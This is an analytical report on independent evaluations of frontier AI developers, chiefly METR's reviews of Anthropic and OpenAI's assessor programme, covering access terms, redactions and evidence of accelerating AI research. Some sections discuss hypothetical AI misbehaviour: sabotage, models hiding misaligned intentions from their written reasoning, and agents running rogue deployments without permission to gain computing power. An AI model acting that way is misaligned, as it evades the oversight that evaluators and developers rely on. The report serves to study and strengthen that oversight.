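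The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which was based on longer private reports to each company. A participating company could keep a fact out of the public version by not approving it.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, even though the review appeared five days after Anthropic said that it couldn't veto METR's work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they had agreed to do the review before that announcement and expected different terms in future. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, without employee-like access. Anthropic checked the review before publication and redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor edits in response to its feedback but changed none of their conclusions.

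The November reports are harder to classify. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) both state that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is far broader than a right to redact a few narrow categories. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The terms for the October assessment also let METR say whether it agrees with a redaction.

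The more likely explanation is that an older agreement covered this work, since METR's team started at Anthropic on 12 August, two months before the announcement. The other is that the categories are broader in practice than they sound. METR's next report should show which is right. Until then, neither November report is evidence of how the October terms work.

Anthropic used its right to redact the acceleration report, telling METR that it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. In late November, Liam Byrne, chair of a UK parliamentary committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify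 METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. House of Commons committees can formally order people to hand over documents, but the House has few practical ways to punish a refusal.

### Why do redactions of evidence matter if the conclusions survive?

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident but writes in a personal capacity. In Cotra's view, researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify. Readers of a financial audit can accept a one-line opinion because they know roughly what the auditor did to reach it. AI evaluation has no such standard, so a reader who sees only the conclusion has to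 trust the evaluator's judgement on open scientific questions.

Published evidence also lets outsiders judge the evaluators. If outsiders see only "risk is low", they can't tell a lenient evaluator from a careful one, and a company could choose the lenient one without hurting its reputation.

Cotra's third reason for publishing details conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting them. Companies face social and legal obstacles to sharing details with competitors in private, so they learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents. Cotra wants those documents to be detailed enough for a competitor to copy the method, whereas Anthropic redacts information because competitors might use it. Each position is reasonable for some information. Publishing how a company monitors its agents would mostly help competitors be safer, while publishing how it speeds up training would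 mostly help them be faster. The difficult cases are facts that do both, such as how much of a company's research its own models now carry out. Readers need that number to judge the danger, but a competitor could use it to decide where to invest.

Cotra accepts that redactions to protect intellectual property and limits on evaluators' time make full transparency impossible. The Hugging Face report, for example, described METR's methods but not its prompts.

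### Do these terms meet the evaluators' own minimum conditions?

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations, sets minimum operating conditions. METR, SecureBio and Transluce adopted it early, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions it works under at OpenAI. Its September letter sets five further conditions for embedded evaluators and cites AEF-1 as an example of how to standardise such terms.

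**Independence.** Besides the rules on ownership, business ties and payment described earlier, the letter requires evaluators to keep full editorial control. Transluce says it has editorial control, but it may not publish anything about internal models, which is a large exception. METR's October terms come closer to meeting the requirement.

OpenAI does fairly well at using **several evaluators with different expertise**. It chose four organisations that cover different subjects, and Mowshowitz, who is critical of the terms, thinks they are good choices. The letter also asks companies to let evaluators say where they disagree with one another.

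Evaluators should be able to publish their evidence, subject only to time-limited redactions for a short list of permitted reasons: intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety. The time limit matters because a training method worth hiding today may be common knowledge in two years, and an evaluator could then release the redacted passages. White's letter gives no date for releasing the information Anthropic withheld. White also asks for unfiltered communication with the company's board. Transluce has this, since it can take its concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

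**Protection from retaliation** covers lawsuits and loss of funding, so that an evaluator can survive an unflattering report. Transluce's list of terms mentions neither. The dismissals at OpenAI raise a related concern about retaliation against employees, which no contract with an outside evaluator can fully remove.

METR's access at Anthropic, as Anthropic describes it, appears to come close to that of highly privileged employees. OpenAI's arrangements don't come close to that level. Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

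### Has OpenAI kept its chief executive's pledge?

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She says interviews are important because employees "tell you what you're missing". None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

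Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees who can talk to the assessors. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to report something awkward about a manager would probably not approach them under those terms.

A second control limits what Apollo Research can publish. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo Research can publish this if it finds independent proof, for example in the logs, or if OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If there is no such proof and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said. A careful auditor would look for corroboration anyway, so the rule does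 little harm when logs exist, but it does more when the only evidence is what people remember, such as whether anyone at a meeting objected.

OpenAI says it grants access according to what each evaluation needs, including to some of the same resources its own researchers use, such as source code and training data. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

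Limiting access to what a task requires is ordinary security practice, and it is a good reason not to give unlimited access to a team that studies alignment tests. It is a weaker reason to restrict conversations, because an interview doesn't give anyone a copy of the model's weights. It doesn't explain the ban on publishing results about internal models, since OpenAI could already redact the confidential parts.

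Mowshowitz concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment, but welcomes OpenAI doing this much voluntarily. OpenAI presents the programme as keeping its promises under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. Both conclusions look right on the published terms. The Accord, as Anthropic describes it, asks companies to partner with outside evaluators, which OpenAI has done. Altman promised employee-like access, but one of the assessors says it doesn't have that.

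In September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Its position had changed by November, when its agreement described "scoped rules of access" and called the project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations. Apollo Research had little bargaining power beyond refusing to take part, but it did insist on the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

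### What can the companies still decide alone?

OpenAI decides which models and training runs the assessors see, and whether to grant their requests for more. It must also approve Transluce's staff before they start, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a company could also use such a power to keep out a persistent critic. If Transluce disagrees with a decision, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but it is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and no outside body can overrule it.

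*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September also let it ask for time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes its findings. That makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because a patch can't fix that. An evaluator should insist on a limit, such as the 30 business days in the EU's Code of Practice, because a delay without an end date would let OpenAI block publication.

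Anthropic has less control over what METR publishes, but it wrote the redaction categories and can require redactions within them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) mentions this power in covering the October announcement. METR can object publicly, but it can't publish the disputed passage. An independent referee with access to both versions could settle such disputes without making the passage public.

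Both companies chose their evaluators, and either could decline to renew an arrangement after a damaging report. An evaluator can't prevent that by contract, but it can make it more visible with a clause requiring the company to announce the date and reason if it ends access early. Such a clause would reveal no trade secrets, and a company that intended to keep its promise would lose nothing by agreeing to it.

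## What evidence have outside reviewers used, and what did it show?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published several reviews of risk inside frontier AI companies. Its access ranged from a single document to eleven weeks with internal data. That access did not grow steadily, since one of the lightest reviews came out in October 2026, while METR's deepest assessment was still under way.

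### How far can a reviewer get by reading?

The lightest review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, examined what Anthropic wrote about misalignment in its August 2026 risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. The reviewers' only source was the internal version of that report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case for low risk on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent some of the possible harm. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, so in effect they relied on the first claim and gave the others much less weight. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently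 ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different danger, AI automating research and development. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 doing this was very low. METR read the report and some non-public material. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought showed little because the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

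METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The absence of such reports is evidence only after a release, so a reviewer deciding before then could not have used it.

In both reviews, METR agreed with the company that the risk was low without accepting much of the company's argument. METR agreed because the models' abilities were limited, a reason that will no longer hold once models improve.

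### One answer that changed after a follow-up question

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on more kinds of evidence. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 taking misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR worked on its review from 20 August to late October 2025 and used these sources:

- drafts of the report, with and without redactions
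- a critique of the report by an internal Anthropic team that stress-tests its alignment work
- sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence with which Anthropic had ruled out a higher level of autonomy
- Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist of assumptions, followed by written and spoken answers to further questions
- an interview with one employee
- permission to ask Apollo Research what it had seen when it tested an early checkpoint of Opus 4

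The follow-up questions produced the most useful result. The checklist asked, among other things, whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to keep the intentions and stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer appears to have been an honest mistake, but an auditor who accepted the checklist without asking for details would have repeated it.

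The interview was meant to catch wrong answers of this kind. METR asked to speak to employees who hadn't seen the company's responses, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on Slack. METR managed only one interview before it published, and found no substantial inconsistency. That is very little evidence. If one in five knowledgeable employees would have contradicted the checklist, a single interview would miss the problem 80% of the time. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models. (Effective compute adjusts computing power for improvements in algorithms.)

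METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It fully agreed with one of the three general claims behind this conclusion, that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks. It "mostly" agreed with the other two, that the model couldn't hide its reasoning on such tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might have misaligned tendencies that worked like instincts and never appeared in its written reasoning. This possibility slightly reduced METR's confidence, but METR thought it unlikely and, given the model's limited abilities, not a significant sabotage risk.

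### Could a model go rogue inside four companies?

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined whether AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could cause harm on purpose. The examination ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR's announcement, which appears in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, says the companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. METR also placed a red-teamer, David Rein, inside Anthropic, where he found several weaknesses that a model could exploit, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

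METR sorted its findings into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that models at all four companies had all three for a "minimal rogue deployment", in which agents run without permission in pursuit of their own goals, such as getting more computing power. An outsider with an ordinary API account could have tested some of the means. But to judge opportunity, METR needed to know what permissions the agents had and who was watching them, which it could not have learned by querying the models.

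METR called the exercise a pilot. Its finding is about what the models could have started, and doesn't imply that any of them did so or that an attempt was likely. It covers one month, and the companies kept changing their models and controls afterward. Apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions, an advantage readers don't have with METR's later work on Anthropic.

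### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's research data

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic used the deepest access to company records of any of these reviews. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data that Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises as performance figures for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also lists metrics from two stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speedup, and forecasts for a future model. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

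According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. The access it did get exceeded its expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests.

| Source | What METR learned from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate | The result depends heavily on the method of analysis |
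| Dates when most staff first got each model | Where unreleased models belong on the timeline | Only the company can supply them |
| Training compute | Faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration | The figures are Anthropic's own |
| Interviews | How AI had changed daily research, and what else had changed | Staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI |
| Slack polls | Staff felt about 12 times faster at their own work | Informal votes by emoji, about personal speed only |
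| Training metrics, internal analyses and forecasts | Much of what shaped METR's overall judgment | Anthropic redacted key parts |

The polls are the only internal messages that public accounts of the assessment describe in any detail, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. They are compatible with a much smaller speedup for the company. Suppose hands-on work used to take 55% of the time from an idea to a result, and the rest was spent waiting for training runs and other people. If AI makes the hands-on work 12 times faster but doesn't shorten the waiting, the whole process becomes only about twice as fast.

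The benchmark evidence is more convincing. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast this score rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Rate of improvement, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
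| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two readings of the lower figure for all developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Models also increasingly score close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

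Of the evidence that an outsider could not have reproduced, the unreleased models made the biggest difference. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with Anthropic making one big jump with its Mythos model and then continuing at the old pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out. According to Brinsa, METR took the more cautious position that the internal models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. METR also warned that an unusually slow period before late 2025 could make the later speedup look larger than it was.

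Interviews provided evidence about what caused the acceleration. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident that compute was not the explanation and thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. By the simplest arithmetic, if the pace had doubled, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

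Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Ajeya Cotra, a METR colleague, read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. If so, the result is a little more credible, since the reviewers would have changed their minds because of the evidence.

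The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that someone can grade. AP (2026) soon reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, without mentioning the kind of task or the period METR used for comparison.

Two parts of the process weaken the assessment. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic withdrew this part midway, before METR reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. This seems an adequate remedy for a team this small, though keeping the person off the project would have avoided the conflict.

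### What did Anthropic redact?

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The right-hand column below lists the withheld categories, as Bot Mutiny describes them, beside public evidence on the same subjects.

| Subject | Public | Withheld |
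|---|---|---|
| Progress of the models | Trend in the combined benchmark score, including unreleased models | Key intermediate measures |
| Causes | Compute growth ruled out; AI's share put at about 80% | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Limits on further acceleration | No obvious bottleneck over the next year | Details of the bottlenecks METR considered |
| The future | METR's general view of the risk | Details of forecasts |

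In October 2025, Anthropic made small redactions to its sabotage report. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions, found the redactions reasonable on balance, and identified only two whose content affected its assessment. Both concerned how models had changed between generations. The November 2026 redactions, however, affected the main question of the assessment, and METR wrote that they leave readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

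Readers can check the public reasoning about benchmarks, but it is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. To narrow that range to "around twice", they have to trust METR's reading of evidence that outsiders can't examine, so they can't tell whether METR gave a particular internal measure too much weight. METR itself noted that it could lose access to companies later if it criticised redactions.

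Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Publishing everything would let more people argue about the evidence, but it might not settle the question.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, publicly defended them on the same grounds. This reason is plausible for estimates of algorithmic progress, which could help a competitor decide what to work on. It is less clear that it applies to every detail of the bottlenecks, since a competitor would presumably have run into some of them itself.

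White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, told the UK parliamentary committee that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This is some corroboration, because Anthropic's staff have seen the redacted evidence. But Anthropic isn't neutral, because a high estimate of the speed of progress supports its own policy. In the same letter, White uses that speed to explain why Amodei wants the industry to slow down.

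The competitive argument applies much less to confidential review than to publication. Byrne (2026) made this point in a reply the same day and asked for the unredacted report in confidence by 11 December. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena it. A small group of readers who can't publish the evidence but can say whether it supports METR's estimate would give the public a second opinion with little harm to Anthropic.

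### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling of the rate of AI progress is a warning sign if automation plausibly caused much of it. In August 2026 the company therefore had to say how close it was to that point. The public risk report lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes since the previous report.

| | What Anthropic wrote in August 2026 |
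|---|---|
| Public version | AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version | The central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the public version, reporting that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR, which had both versions, worked out from figures in the private one that a leading indicator at Anthropic put the speedup at 1.97. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

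METR's point looks right, because nobody can measure this quantity to within 0.03. If the indicator had a standard error of 0.3, which is generous to Anthropic given the ranges METR found later, an estimate of 1.97 would leave about a 46% chance that the true value was above two. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it would have put the chance lower, but still far from negligible. The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess, but it omitted how close the odds were to even, which readers needed to know to judge whether a warning threshold had been crossed.

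In its companion review of that section, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold by then. These conclusions are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. A reviewer with only the public report could not have found the discrepancy between the versions, because each is coherent when read alone.

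### Which assurance levels did these reviews reach?

The ratings below are judgments based on what METR and others have published about each review. Access was so uneven that models, records and governance have separate ratings. The ratings cover only the evidence METR had, not requirements such as funding.

| METR's work | Models | Records | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | No tests | Part of AAL-1: one internal report | Only what that report describes |
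| Automated research review, May 2026 | Part of AAL-1, from METR's separate tests | AAL-1 | None known |
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Part of AAL-1, from METR's earlier tests | AAL-1, and some of AAL-2 | Part of AAL-1: an internal critique and a question about whistleblowing |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | AAL-1, and some of AAL-2 | Some of AAL-2, on the control of agents | Little known |
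| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | No tests | AAL-2, for research data | Below AAL-1 |

The November assessment reaches AAL-2 for records because METR analysed internal data directly and used it to test the company's written claims, as the figure of 1.97 shows. It doesn't reach AAL-3 because Anthropic could refuse requests and withdrew a planned check. Under a single rating that required every element, it would fall below AAL-1 because METR ran no tests on the models, although such tests would have added little to a question about the pace of research. METR's three-week test of OpenAI's agent monitoring also examined a narrow question in depth.

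In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year, given enough investment. By December, reviewers had shown that much of AAL-2 was feasible, but apparently nobody had completed an AAL-2 audit that combined models, records and governance at one company. The estimate could still have been correct, since it was about feasibility and not completed audits. The obstacles in these cases look more like limits on scope and publication than missing technology. For example, Anthropic had the data on its compute allocation and had at first been willing to show it.

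The estimate that AAL-3 may be achievable in early 2027 now looks optimistic. AAL-3 requires continuous oversight, which METR's continuing presence at Anthropic could supply. But it also requires white-box access and detailed logs, and none of the published reviews had close to that level of access.

No outside reviewer is known to have read a frontier developer's board minutes, or to have followed a release decision from the first test result to the deployment logs. None is known to have matched all of a developer's chips against its declared training runs, inspected its data centres for undeclared runs, or checked its complete file of user complaints. None is known to have had unrestricted access to the weights of a leading closed model. Weights are dangerous to share and chips are laborious to check, but minutes and approval records pose neither problem, and they probably contain fewer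 trade secrets than the training metrics that Anthropic has already let METR see.
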